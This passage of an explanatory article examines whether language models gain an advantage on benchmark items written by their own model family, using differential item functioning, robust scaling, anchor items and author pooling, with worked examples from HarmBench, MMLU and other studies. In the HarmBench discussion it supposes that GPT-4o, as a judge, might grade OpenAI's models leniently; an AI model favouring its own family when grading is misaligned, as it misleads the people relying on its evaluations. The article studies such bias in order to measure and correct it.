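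*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) fits a similar equation to results from 16 language models. One model describes a tree-structured expression in text, and another reconstructs the expression from that text. The equation has terms for the reader's skill, the writer's clarity and the expression's difficulty, but none for a particular pairing of writer and reader, so it can't show whether models are unusually good at reading their own text or text by models in their family.

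The writers in that study varied in clarity about twice as much as the readers varied in reading skill, with standard deviations of 1.93 and 0.98 logits. This is a good reason to keep easiness in the equation. A clear writer helps every reader, and without that term, differences in clarity could hide a gain of 0.3.

### Are human-written items neutral?

The crossed design is only as good as its anchor. Any tilt in the human-written items passes straight into the estimated gains, in opposite directions for the two families. In the example above, the true gains are 0.3 each:

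| Fault in the human-written items | A's lead on them | A's apparent gain | B's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A had seen some in training, worth 0.2 logits to it | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The writers used A to draft half of them | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The writers kept items that A failed, which costs it 0.2 logits | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The sum stays at 0.6 throughout, so a bad anchor can shift the blame from one family to the other but can't create or hide the combined effect. (This is true of two families whose own items are measured correctly. With only one author and a human anchor, the whole error lands on that author's gain.)

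Contamination is the best-documented fault. Yuan and colleagues found signs of it on both of their human-written tests, which is why a published test is a risky anchor. The effect would cancel if all model families had memorised the items equally, but developers use different data and filter it differently. New items that have never been online avoid the problem, but they are expensive to produce, which partly defeats the purpose of having a model write the test.

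It is harder to rule out that the people writing the items used a language model. A writer paid by the item has a reason to ask a chatbot for a draft, and the items would still be credited to a human. The third row of the table assumes that each drafted item gives A the same 0.3-logit advantage as an item A wrote alone. Careful editing would probably reduce that advantage, especially if the writer worked out the answer key independently, because wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias in *Silencer*. Builders who need an anchor should at least ask writers which tools they used and have someone else solve each item without a model.

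The last row describes the problem of adversarial filtering. People wrote ANLI's items to make a particular model answer wrongly, so those items would be a poor anchor for that model.

#### Differences in subject

Even if human-written items have none of these faults, they may cover a different mix of subjects from the items the model wrote. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.6 logits in genetics and trails by 0.2 in ecology. On a human-written biology test that is half genetics and half ecology, A leads by an average of 0.2. If A writes a test that is three-quarters genetics and one-quarter ecology, it leads by 0.4. The crossed design then gives A a gain of 0.2, although A's answer keys are correct and its wording favors neither model.

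As in the previous section's algebra and geometry example, the cause is a single ability score that mixes several skills. The solution is to let each family's strength vary by subject and to estimate the author's gain within subjects.

But if the test's specification doesn't set the mix of subjects, A's choice of genetics is part of its author advantage as defined in the first section, and this correction would understate that advantage. Reporting the gain with and without the correction shows how much comes from the choice of subjects and how much from the answer keys and wording.

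#### Using more than one anchor

An analyst can check a human-written anchor against a second one with different writers and sources. If A leads B by 0.2 on one and 0.25 on the other, the anchor is probably good enough. If the leads are 0 and 0.4, at least one anchor is biased or the two measure different skills, and A's gain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Wallin and Huang recommend reporting such a range instead of picking the version that fits best, and a developer with an interest in the result should have to do the same.

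The anchor also has to be large. For two models that each pass about half of *n* items, the standard error of the lead is about √(8/*n*) logits. With 200 human-written items it is 0.2, so the 95% margin of error on A's gain would be about 0.4 even with an unlimited number of items by A. That is larger than the gain in the example. Reducing the standard error of the gain to 0.1 takes about 1,600 human-written items and 1,600 by A. Averaging over several models in each family reduces the number of items needed, but by less than it would if related models' results were independent.

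### Can robust methods replace an anchor?

Finding the neutral items from the response matrix alone would avoid the expense of human-written items. Several newer DIF methods try to do this. They replace the anchor chosen in advance with an assumption about how DIF is distributed over the items.

*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item gives its own estimate of the difference in ability between the groups. If no item has DIF, these estimates differ only by chance. The method takes a weighted average of the estimates, then recalculates it with less weight on estimates further from the average and none on those beyond a set distance. It repeats this until the average stops changing, then flags any item with no weight for DIF.

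Halpin (2024), in *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling*, proves that with enough test-takers this average settles on the most common value among the items. How much bias it can tolerate therefore depends on the pattern:

- **The biased items all share the same bias.** The method finds the true difference if fewer than half the items are biased.
- **Every biased item has a different bias.** In principle two unbiased items are enough, because theirs is the only value that occurs twice.

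A general author advantage looks more like the first pattern. If the author wrote 60% of the items and gains 0.4 logits on each, the most common value is the biased one. The method would then overstate the family's ability by 0.4 logits and flag the neutral 40% of items. If the author wrote exactly half, two values 0.4 logits apart are equally common. In Halpin's simulations with half the items biased, the estimates split into two clusters, one around the true value and one around the biased value.

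Chen, Li and colleagues instead choose the value of *c* that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. In the Rasch model, this means treating the median item as neutral. The rule works when more than half the items are free of DIF, so it gives the correct answer in Wallin and Huang's five-item example, where three are. On the test where one author wrote 60% of the items, the median item is one of that author's, so the rule makes the same mistake.

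The method is less likely to work on the second pattern than the theorem suggests. Halpin cautions that the error in each item's estimate must be much smaller than the differences between the items' true values. With the 120 models of the previous section, the standard error was about 0.5 logits per item. Reliably telling a bias of 0.3 from one of 0.5 might take a standard error near 0.05, which means about 12,000 models. With fewer, a spread of biases centred on 0.4 looks like one noisy cluster at 0.4, and the method settles on that value. A test written entirely by one model may also have no unbiased items to find.

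#### Where robust methods do help

The bias is easier to detect if it comes from wrong answer keys, because these affect only some items. In the earlier example, 12% of the keys were wrong, and the author matched them 70% of the time, against 20% for a rival. If the two models are equally able, the author has an advantage of 2.2 logits on about one item in eight and none on the others, or about 0.27 logits averaged over the test. The most common gap between the models is then zero, their true difference in ability, and the items with wrong keys are extreme outliers.

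Halpin's 2024 paper gives a statistic for this situation, the ordinary average of the items' estimates minus their robust average. In the example, it would be about 0.27 logits, the whole advantage from the keys, and calculating it would require no human-written items. If the test's wording gave an equal advantage on every item, that advantage would add nothing to the statistic. A single-author test can therefore reveal the part of the author's advantage that comes from a minority of items, which was probably the larger part in *Silencer*.

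Halpin applied the statistic to the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-item physics test that 371 men and 360 women took at the start of a college course. The men's lead was 1.00 standard deviations by the ordinary average and 0.88 by the robust one. Halpin concludes that DIF inflated the gap by about 0.1 and that a large difference in physics knowledge remains. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because if every item had favoured men by a further 0.3, the robust average would have included that bias in the apparent difference in knowledge.

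These methods are hard to apply to language models because they need large samples. Halpin recommends about 350 test-takers per group, and in the simulations with 200 per group the method lost much of its advantage over older methods. No developer has 350 distinct models. Running one model 350 times would not help, because every run shares that model's strengths and gaps, which would also show up as DIF. The 2.2-logit gap is large enough to detect in a much smaller sample, but it applies only to the model that wrote the test, and other models in its family seem to repeat its errors far less reliably.

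#### Combining the methods with authorship

The methods work better for inspecting the items than for choosing an anchor. Strobl and colleagues shift one group's item difficulties relative to the other's and calculate at each position how unequally the DIF is spread over the items. They measure this with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. A high value means that a few items have nearly all the DIF, and several peaks suggest several clusters of items.

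Suppose the plot for a test of mixed authorship has two peaks 0.4 logits apart, and nearly all the items around one peak are by A. We can identify the neutral peak from the list of who wrote each item, but not from the plot alone. Halpin (2022) explains that when half the items share the same bias, swapping which half is treated as biased doesn't change the fit, so only an outside criterion can determine which items are biased. Halpin's free software, *robustDIF* (2026), reads the output of standard item response programs, so an analyst with a large enough crossed design could try this with little extra work.

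Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread or mostly in one direction among the unsolved problems for methods without an anchor. An author's advantage on a test it wrote alone may well be both. The plot would then have a single peak, and we would need items by another author to tell whether that peak is at zero or at 0.4.

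## What differential item functioning has shown about language models

Several studies, nearly all from 2026, have applied DIF analysis to language models. They compare model families, developers and languages, and one compares chatbots with students. None tests whether a family does better on items that one of its own models wrote. They do show how much families differ on items from other sources, and an author advantage would have to be distinguishable from those differences.

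### Five model families on five benchmarks

Leaderboards often rank one model above another on a lead of less than one percentage point. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) asked whether such rankings stay the same if the benchmark keeps only the items with the least DIF between model families.

Zheng and Yang used published results on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which together test knowledge, reasoning and common sense. Each response matrix covers between 1,823 and 5,000 models. There are so many because anyone can download a published model, train it a little further and upload the result. They sorted the models by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

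#### Adjusting for ability

Their equation has three terms:

logit P(pass) = ability on the skills the item needs + easiness + family effect

Each model has a profile of strengths instead of a single ability, and each item has a matching profile of demands. Multiplying the two profiles entry by entry and adding the products gives the ability term. The method learns both profiles from the response matrix without seeing the family labels. To choose the number of skills, it checks how well its predictions hold for models and items it has not yet used. It settled on 8 skills for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. (These are statistical patterns, and need not match anything a person would call a skill.)

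The family effect is the difference between families that remains after that. The five effects add up to zero on each item, and the item's DIF is the gap between the most and least favoured families.

#### Choosing items with one half of the models and scoring the other

If the same models were used to select the items and then scored on them, chance quirks in their answers would influence the result twice. Zheng and Yang therefore split the models' owners, meaning the accounts that published them, into two halves. They used one half's models to select low-DIF items, scored the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves.

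Within each subject and difficulty level, the researchers kept the half of the items with the least differential item functioning. They weighted these items so that every subject and level counted as much as in the full test. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random half-length tests with the same mix of subjects and levels. Any half-length test will reverse the order of some pairs of models with close scores by chance, and the random tests show how many reversals to expect.

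A near-tied pair here is two models from different owners and families whose scores on the full benchmark differ by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
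| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random tests reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did. Half the pairs would reverse if the two orders were unrelated, so a lead of under one point on MMLU-Pro barely predicted which model would lead on its low-DIF items. The broad rankings hardly changed, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families, close or not, reversed.

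WinoGrande shows no effect. It is the shortest of the five tests, with 1,267 items, and scoring on a random half of them already reverses about a third of the near-ties.

#### How much of the effect comes from families

Part of this increase is unrelated to differences between families, because near-tied models from the same family also swapped places more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones, by 10.2 to 10.5 points on the four benchmarks. That is more than half of the 16.9-point increase on BIG-Bench Hard. The part specific to pairs from different families ranges from 6.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard to 18.0 on MMLU-Pro.

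The size of the effect also depends on the method. When Zheng and Yang replaced their ability adjustment with a more conventional statistical model, the excess on the four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points but stayed clearly above zero. WinoGrande still showed no significant effect.

The item patterns are repeatable. Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The patterns also repeated on WinoGrande, so an item can reliably favour a family without changing the order of models with close scores.

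This replication is a little weaker than it sounds. Two owners who start from the same Llama weights will end up with models that share many quirks, so splitting the models by owner does not make the halves independent. The item patterns probably come from what each family's models have in common rather than from one uploader's training, but the replication does not show whether a future Llama model trained from scratch would have the same patterns.

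Scoring models only on the low-DIF items did not consistently help or hurt any family. Each family's average rose relative to the full benchmark in at least one case and fell in at least one other. It is also unclear what makes an item favour a family. Zheng and Yang took 50 items per benchmark with repeatable DIF, paired each with a similar item without it, and had two language models label all of them without being told which items had DIF. None of the ten yes-or-no features they checked reliably separated the two groups. For example, the groups differed by 9.6 points in how often items involved space or time according to one model's labels, but by 0.8 according to the other's.

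Zheng and Yang don't recommend the low-DIF half as a better test. An item can show DIF and still belong in the test, as with the breast cancer question for nurses.

### Refusing harmful requests: from 13 flagged items to one

HarmBench is a set of 400 requests that a safe model should refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' HarmBench results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two judges, GPT-4o and a Llama 3.1 model, had graded every response. The researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, which left 398 usable items.

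Stewart and colleagues tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method with three ability bands. Because they were testing so many items, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without any DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima.

With a single refusal score for each model, they flagged 13 items. They then divided the items into three types and gave each model a separate ability for each type:

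| Ability used for matching | Items | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 |
| Requests within a longer context | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for copyrighted text | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the items by seven topics of harm instead gave a similar result, with two items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel, both about cybercrime.

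Evidence other than DIF also supports using three scores. A statistical model with three abilities predicted held-out results better than the best model with one. Language models' ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with their ability on direct requests, while their abilities on direct requests and the third type correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, and much less on its readiness to refuse.

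Stewart and colleagues also compared models available only through their developers with models whose weights are published. The first group averaged 0.78 on HarmBench and the second averaged 0.51, but no item showed significant DIF between them.

### How several abilities can look like bias

Suppose a safety test has 300 requests for dangerous help and 100 for copyrighted text, all of difficulty 0. Developer Y's models have an ability of 0 on both kinds. Developer X's models have an ability of 0.2 on the dangerous requests and −0.6 on the copyright requests.

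| | Dangerous requests | Copyright requests | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| Developer Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Because the two developers' models have the same total scores, a DIF analysis treats them as equally able. It finds every copyright item 0.6 logits harder for X's models, which is moderate DIF on the ETS scale, and each dangerous request 0.2 logits easier for them, which is negligible. The analyst therefore reports 100 items as biased against X, but the items are sound. X's models are worse at withholding copyrighted text, and a copyright test should show that. If the analyst matches models on their copyright scores alone, the DIF disappears.

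Language models are very prone to the problem that arose with algebra and geometry in human tests. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examines 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Two of them, each with 70 billion parameters, differed by seven correct answers over 5,761 items, although one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

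Answering habits that are not abilities have a similar effect. In the same study, which models passed which items depended partly on which answer was correct. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" does better on items where "yes" is right. If a whole family leans that way, those items will show DIF in its favour, whatever their subject.

#### When separate scores hide a real bias

The same response matrix could arise if X's and Y's models were equally good at withholding copyrighted text, but the judges misread how X's models decline such requests and marked many of the refusals as failures. Matching on the copyright items would again make the DIF disappear, because the judging error would affect all of those items equally and so lower X's estimated copyright ability. A test written by one model has the same problem on a larger scale, since DIF analysis can't detect a bias that affects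 every item equally.

The fall from 13 flags to one has two possible explanations. Stewart and colleagues describe it as consistent with mixed abilities, but not as proof that the developers' models respond alike. The grading also gives some cause for doubt, because GPT-4o was one of the judges and OpenAI's models were one of the groups. If GPT-4o were equally lenient towards OpenAI's models on every item, that would raise their estimated ability without causing DIF. If it were lenient only on some kinds of request, those items would show DIF unrelated to how the models behave.

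In a study of authorship, adjusting too flexibly for skill is a serious risk because it can hide the advantage being studied. Suppose model A wrote a third of a test, and every member of its family gains 0.4 logits on those items. A statistical method that infers skills from the response matrix could mistake this advantage for a skill, since both appear as a group of items on which certain models do unusually well. Zheng and Yang's method allows up to 128 skills, so it could learn "good at A's items" as one of them and remove the advantage before measuring DIF. This is not a criticism of their study, which had no authors to compare. But an analyst looking for author advantage should take the list of skills from the test's specification, or estimate abilities only from items by other authors.

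### Chatbots against students, and one language against another

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared chatbots with 931 high school students on a 22-item chemistry test and with over 4,800 test-takers on a 40-item section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered both tests 20 times.

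Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test. On the chemistry test, two subject experts concluded that chatbots did better than equally able students on questions with clear formal rules and avoided some misconceptions common among students. The chatbots did worse on diagrams, on subtle wording and on long calculations.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many more items, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam, and Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that it is noisy. But on all 20 items that both methods flagged, the published tables disagree about which group the item favours, which looks like a reversed sign in one of them. One chemistry item that 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered correctly appears in the Mantel-Haenszel table as favouring chatbots. Adjusting for ability could hardly have reversed the result, since the two groups had similar average scores.

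To look for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and ran both analyses again. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but in chemistry it often flagged three items that also correlated poorly with the rest of the test. This check is useful, and other researchers could adapt it by comparing random groups of unrelated models. However, it is incomplete because the students in each sample were all different people, whereas the chatbot responses came from six models answering repeatedly.

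#### The same item in another language

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had about 100 models answer translated versions of the same questions. The groups are languages, and an item shows DIF if translation makes it harder or easier than expected for that language overall.

| | Languages | Items with significant DIF relative to English | Average shift in difficulty |
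|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, school mathematics problems | 11 | 48.3% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU, knowledge questions | 7 | 31.8% | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

These are large shifts, several times the author advantage of 0.4 logits in the earlier examples. They depend on the anchor items, which Dhar and colleagues chose from the results by taking the quarter whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. A translation fault common to all the items would therefore look like a harder language. The models were also small, all under 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better in Swahili. Still, a study of authorship should have every author write in the same language, or researchers may mistake the effect of translation for an effect of the author.

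#### Model-written items for children

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues gave fourth-grade pupils in Poland a mix of questions written by a language model and questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The researchers corrected only small, obvious errors and removed duplicates.

The model-written items did not differ from the TIMSS items in DIF, but they were worse in other ways. Many were too easy or too hard, some distinguished poorly between strong and weak pupils, and some had no correct answer or more than one.

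This is mildly reassuring for schools, but it has little bearing on author advantage, because no language model took the test.

### Few models, related models and uneven abilities

Test makers developed these methods for thousands of unrelated people answering a few dozen items. The HarmBench data instead have more items (398) than test takers (81 models).

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models. They used item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks to simulate response matrices under 18,000 sets of conditions. Classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable results for individual items and for rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow the normal distribution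 (bell curve) that many methods assume.

Language models' abilities often depart from that curve and tend to form clusters. Among the six chatbots, for example, the older and newer versions formed two separate peaks.

#### Which findings are affected

The objection applies most strongly to the HarmBench audit. Stewart and colleagues estimated abilities for only 81 language models, using variational inference, one of the four methods in the simulations. Dhar and colleagues used the same general approach on about 100 language models to fit their simplest item response model, which produced their DIF results. But every model answered every language version, so each comparison had about 100 models on each side, enough to make shifts of more than a logit easy to see.

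Zheng and Yang's analysis is better supported, because their smallest response matrix has 1,823 models and their adjustment does not assume any particular distribution of ability.

The Mantel-Haenszel calculation doesn't assume one either, since it only compares models within a band. But clusters can still leave it with few useful comparisons, if most of one group falls in the top band and most of the other in the bottom band. Eleven Anthropic models spread evenly over three bands would still average fewer than four per band.

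Researchers can also get more information out of each model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that replace pass or fail with a finer measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer or its pass rate over repeated attempts. This makes each cell of the response matrix less noisy, but it doesn't add models. If each of 11 models always passes or always fails an item, measuring that more precisely still leaves a sample of 11.

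Drawing on the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, the same paper recommends checking item recovery. The analyst simulates data with the same number of models and items as the real study, using difficulties chosen in advance, and checks whether the method recovers them. For a DIF study, one could add an advantage of 0.4 logits for one family to the simulated data and see how often the analysis detects it. This takes almost no effort and would show, before any testing began, whether the study was worth running.

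#### Relatives are not separate test-takers

Counting near-identical versions of a model as separate test-takers can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose a developer's 20 models are five models in four near-identical versions each, and the versions always agree on a given item. The group then has five independent test-takers instead of 20. If the other group has the same structure, the standard error doubles and the chi-square falls to a quarter of its value. A chi-square of 8 (p = 0.005) becomes 2 (p = 0.16).

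If nearly all of a developer's models share the quirk, it is a real difference between families, which the DIF analysis is meant to find. A quirk shared only by the four versions of one model is weak evidence about the family, but an ordinary statistical test counts it four times.

The 5,000 simulations in the HarmBench audit don't account for the dependence between related models. They generate each model's results independently once its ability is fixed, so simulated models from the same family agree less than real ones do, and the threshold for flagging an item is probably too low. Stewart and colleagues accept that dependence may have inflated the count of 13 flags. For the difficulties with small, related groups of models, the audit refers to a separate article by Botter, one of its authors, on eight open problems in treating benchmarks as measuring instruments.

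Zheng and Yang allowed at most five models per owner in each family when estimating DIF, and only one when comparing rankings. They also repeated the analysis under nine variations, including a limit of one model per owner and the removal of models whose names marked them as merged, distilled or otherwise derived from others. The four positive results held in every variation. These steps do not remove all dependence among the models, because models from different owners may still descend from the same few sets of published weights.

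The dependence problem limits what researchers can learn about author advantage by downloading more models. With a thousand fine-tuned copies of one Llama model, they could measure very precisely how that model does on Llama's items. But those copies would be poor evidence about the next Llama, which is usually the model a developer wants to test.

### No DIF study has yet compared authors

Grouping models by family on an existing benchmark does not test the effect of authorship. Zheng and Yang compared five families on items that none of those families wrote, and the HarmBench audit did not group items by author. A finding that some MMLU items favour Qwen models therefore does not establish whether they have an advantage on Qwen's own items, or how large it is.

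These studies provide a baseline, because they show that model families differ on particular items even when none of them helped write the test. If Qwen models show an advantage on a fifth of the items Qwen wrote and also on a fifth of the human-written items, authorship has not added to their advantage. To show an effect of authorship, a DIF study would have to find that a family's advantages are larger or more common on items its own models wrote than on other items.

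As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used differential item functioning to test whether language models have an advantage on items written by their own family. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) comes closest. It had models from three families write items for a narrow programming task and recorded which family proposed each item. The model must decide whether a given version of a software package satisfies another package's version requirement. For example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy the constraint ">1" in the Rust language's package system, where ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later.

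The benchmark has 240 items. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 from the same prompt, and the other 60 come from the official tests of the software that applies these rules. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers, computed each answer with two independently written programs, and kept an item only if both programs gave the same answer. Two Claude models, three GPT models and one Gemini model then answered all 240 items.

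Chen and Liu report no significant advantage for models on items written by their own family. The largest gain was 10 points, for GPT-4.1, and it could have been due to chance. The only significant difference was that Gemini scored lower on its own items than on the rest.

This is weaker evidence against an author advantage than it seems. As in BenchBench, the comparison doesn't adjust for ability or difficulty, so Gemini may have written harder questions, which could hide an advantage. The sample is also small. At an accuracy of 80%, with 60 items in one group and 180 in the other, chance can move the difference by about 12 points either way, so an advantage of 5 points could easily go undetected.

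The design also rules out wrong answer keys, the main cause in *Silencer*, because a program sets the key. Each item has a short, fixed form that leaves little room for style, so an author could gain an advantage only through its choice of cases. It might pick cases it finds easy, but it was prompted to choose difficult ones, so it could just as well pick cases it gets wrong. The effect should therefore be small here, but that would not carry over to a test whose author also writes the key.

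Even so, *SemVerBench* has the main elements of a crossed design, since all six models answered items written by three model families and by people. Anyone with the item-level results could estimate each family's gain on its own items relative to the official tests. The estimates would be rough, because with 60 items per source, the margin of error on one model's gain over one rival would be more than a logit, several times any gain one would expect. The official tests are also public, so contamination could distort the comparison.

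## Ways to reduce or correct the author's advantage

Test builders can reduce the author's advantage by splitting the writing among several models, or they can adjust the scores afterwards. Splitting the writing is safer because it helps even if nobody knows how large the advantage is. Nobody has yet run a differential item functioning (DIF) study to measure it directly.

### Sharing the work among several authors

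Yuan and colleagues had groups of three to seven models write a test together, in four steps:

1. Each author lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic or number of reasoning steps. Every author then sees all the lists, merges the best entries into one list and writes its items from that.
2. A randomly chosen author rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the authors answer every question. The author of the item reads their answers and reasoning, then settles the key.
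4. The final test combines items from all the authors, with more from those whose items agree best with the pool.

The first three steps each target one cause of self-bias (choice of subject, wording and wrong answer keys). The last step starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score over the pool. Each author's new weight is the correlation between the models' scores on that author's items and their average scores, or almost zero if the correlation is negative. The calculation repeats until the weights stop changing.

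Across three subjects and two ways of writing test items, these steps cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The average correlation between models' scores on the model-written tests and their scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Pooling does most of the work. For tests written with BenchMaker, the self-bias figures were:

| | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
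| One author, no remedies | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| With equal pooling as well | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

Equal pooling accounts for 74% of the total fall in mathematics, 56% in language and 72% in common sense. Yuan and colleagues don't report pooling without the first three steps, but we can estimate its effect in mathematics. After those steps, pooling cut the figure from 0.1002 to 0.0218. The same proportional cut from the initial 0.1205 would give about 0.026, so the first three steps remove only about another 0.004 once a tester pools authors.

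The third step's weak effect is a little surprising, since wrong keys were the largest cause of self-bias. It is probably weak because the author still makes the final decision on its own key. Seeing the other models' answers made Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys more accurate (from 83% to 88%) but Gemini 2.0 Flash's slightly less accurate.

The weights matter even less, especially in a small pool. With three authors, they lowered self-bias from 0.031 to 0.030, and with seven, from 0.008 to 0.005. They also favor authors that agree with each other, so if several authors are related models that share a bias, an unrelated author with better items could get a low weight. Giving every author an equal share is simpler and works nearly as well.

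### What pooling does to a model outside the pool

If T models write equal shares of a test, each model's own items make up 1/T of it. An advantage of 6 points on those items becomes 6/T points on the whole test, or 1.2 points with five models.

This simple dilution explains the published results almost exactly. Self-bias is relative to a panel's average, and the panel here came from 16 models, so if one model rises by 0.1002 on its own test, the other 15 must fall by an average of 0.1002/15, or 0.0067. In a pool, an author gets the gain on its own share of the items and the small loss on the rest:

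self-bias in a pool = 0.1002/T − 0.0067 × (T − 1)/T

| Number of authors | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bias from the formula | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Self-bias measured with equal pooling | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

By the same arithmetic, a model that wrote none of the items takes the 0.0067 loss on every item, however many authors there are. With seven authors, it ends up about 0.015 behind an equally able author, or 0.9 percentage points if the panel averages 60%. The published self-bias doesn't show this disadvantage because it averages over only the authors.

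A gap of 0.9 points is small, but it always puts the same models at a disadvantage. A new company's first model will usually be an outsider, so every established family in the pool gains a little against it. Adding authors shrinks the gap but doesn't eliminate it. If each author gains 6 points on its own items, it takes 12 unrelated authors to reduce an outsider's disadvantage to half a point.

The models that write the pooled items need to be unrelated. Three of the seven in *Silencer* have Qwen ancestry, so if relatives gained as much as the author, a Qwen model would have an advantage on three-sevenths of the items instead of one-seventh. It is therefore better to divide the items equally among families than among models. Pooling also doesn't fully correct for some models gaining more on their own items than others do. If model A gains 10 points on its own items and model B gains 2, A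 still has a 1.6-point advantage over B when five models contribute equally to the pool.

A tester can remove the author's advantage by using only test-writing models from families that aren't in the comparison. However, the models that write the best tests are often the ones people most want to compare.

### Scoring a family without its own items

Another way to protect models from other families is to exclude each family's results on the items it wrote. An early example is *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), in which ChatGPT, Claude, Vicuna and Bard each wrote 100 questions for the other three and graded their answers.

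If each family's score excludes the items it wrote, the families are scored on different tests, which can distort their ranking. Suppose families A, B and C are equally able, none has an author advantage, and each writes 100 items. All three pass 80% of A's items, 60% of B's and 40% of C's, so each scores 60% on the whole test. Without their own items, A scores 50%, B 60% and C 70%. A ranks last only because it wrote the easiest items.

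*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) rescored every model without the tasks its own family wrote. Models from several families had written the test's 750 tasks, which require the use of software tools. GLM-5.1 originally came second of 24 models with 50.3%, passing 71.9% of its own family's tasks but only 46.4% of the others. After the rescoring it fell to third, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings.

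That correlation was bound to be high, because seven of the 24 models come from families that wrote no tasks, so their scores couldn't change, and even GLM's tasks made up only about 15% of the test. The new scores also aren't adjusted for difficulty. GLM may have gained from writing its tasks, or it may have written easy ones. We can easily check this by looking at the other models' pass rates on those tasks, since Kamiński and colleagues have released the result of every run.

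The conclusion that there is no systematic self-preference is based on an average gap of only +0.5 points between own-family and other tasks. But the individual gaps range from −19 to +28 points, and some come from very few tasks. MiniMax-M3's −19 appears to be based on about 25 tasks, so chance alone could move it by 17 points either way.

#### Linking the scores

The solution is to treat each family's results on its own items as missing and fit the Rasch model to everything else. Other models' results still determine how hard A's items are, so the fit can adjust for A's harder set of items. In the example above, A, B and C would get the same ability estimate. MathDuels already does this for single models, but it still counts each model's attempts at problems written by others in its family.

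Linking assumes that a family gains only on its own items, which may be false if one author learned from another's answers. It also requires the families to have some items or models in common. If the only models were two authors, each would answer only the other's items, and their scores could not be compared. Adding human-written items or a few models from other families would make the comparison possible.

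Excluding the items a model family wrote from its own score reduces precision modestly. If five families each write a fifth of the test, the exclusion widens each family's margin of error by about 12%.

Testers can apply the same idea to filtering. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, kept only items that enough models on a five-model panel had failed, with each model from a different family. This handicaps the panel models. To check whether it also handicaps their relatives, the researchers rescored each family's models on items that at least two of the *other* four panel models had failed, so that the family's own failures didn't affect the selection. Meta's models gained 0.12 and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

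Meta's and DeepSeek's gains persisted when the researchers left out the panel member itself. This is fairly good evidence that models in some families share grammatical blind spots, and a reason to keep all relatives of a tested model out of the filter.

### Correcting scores with DIF

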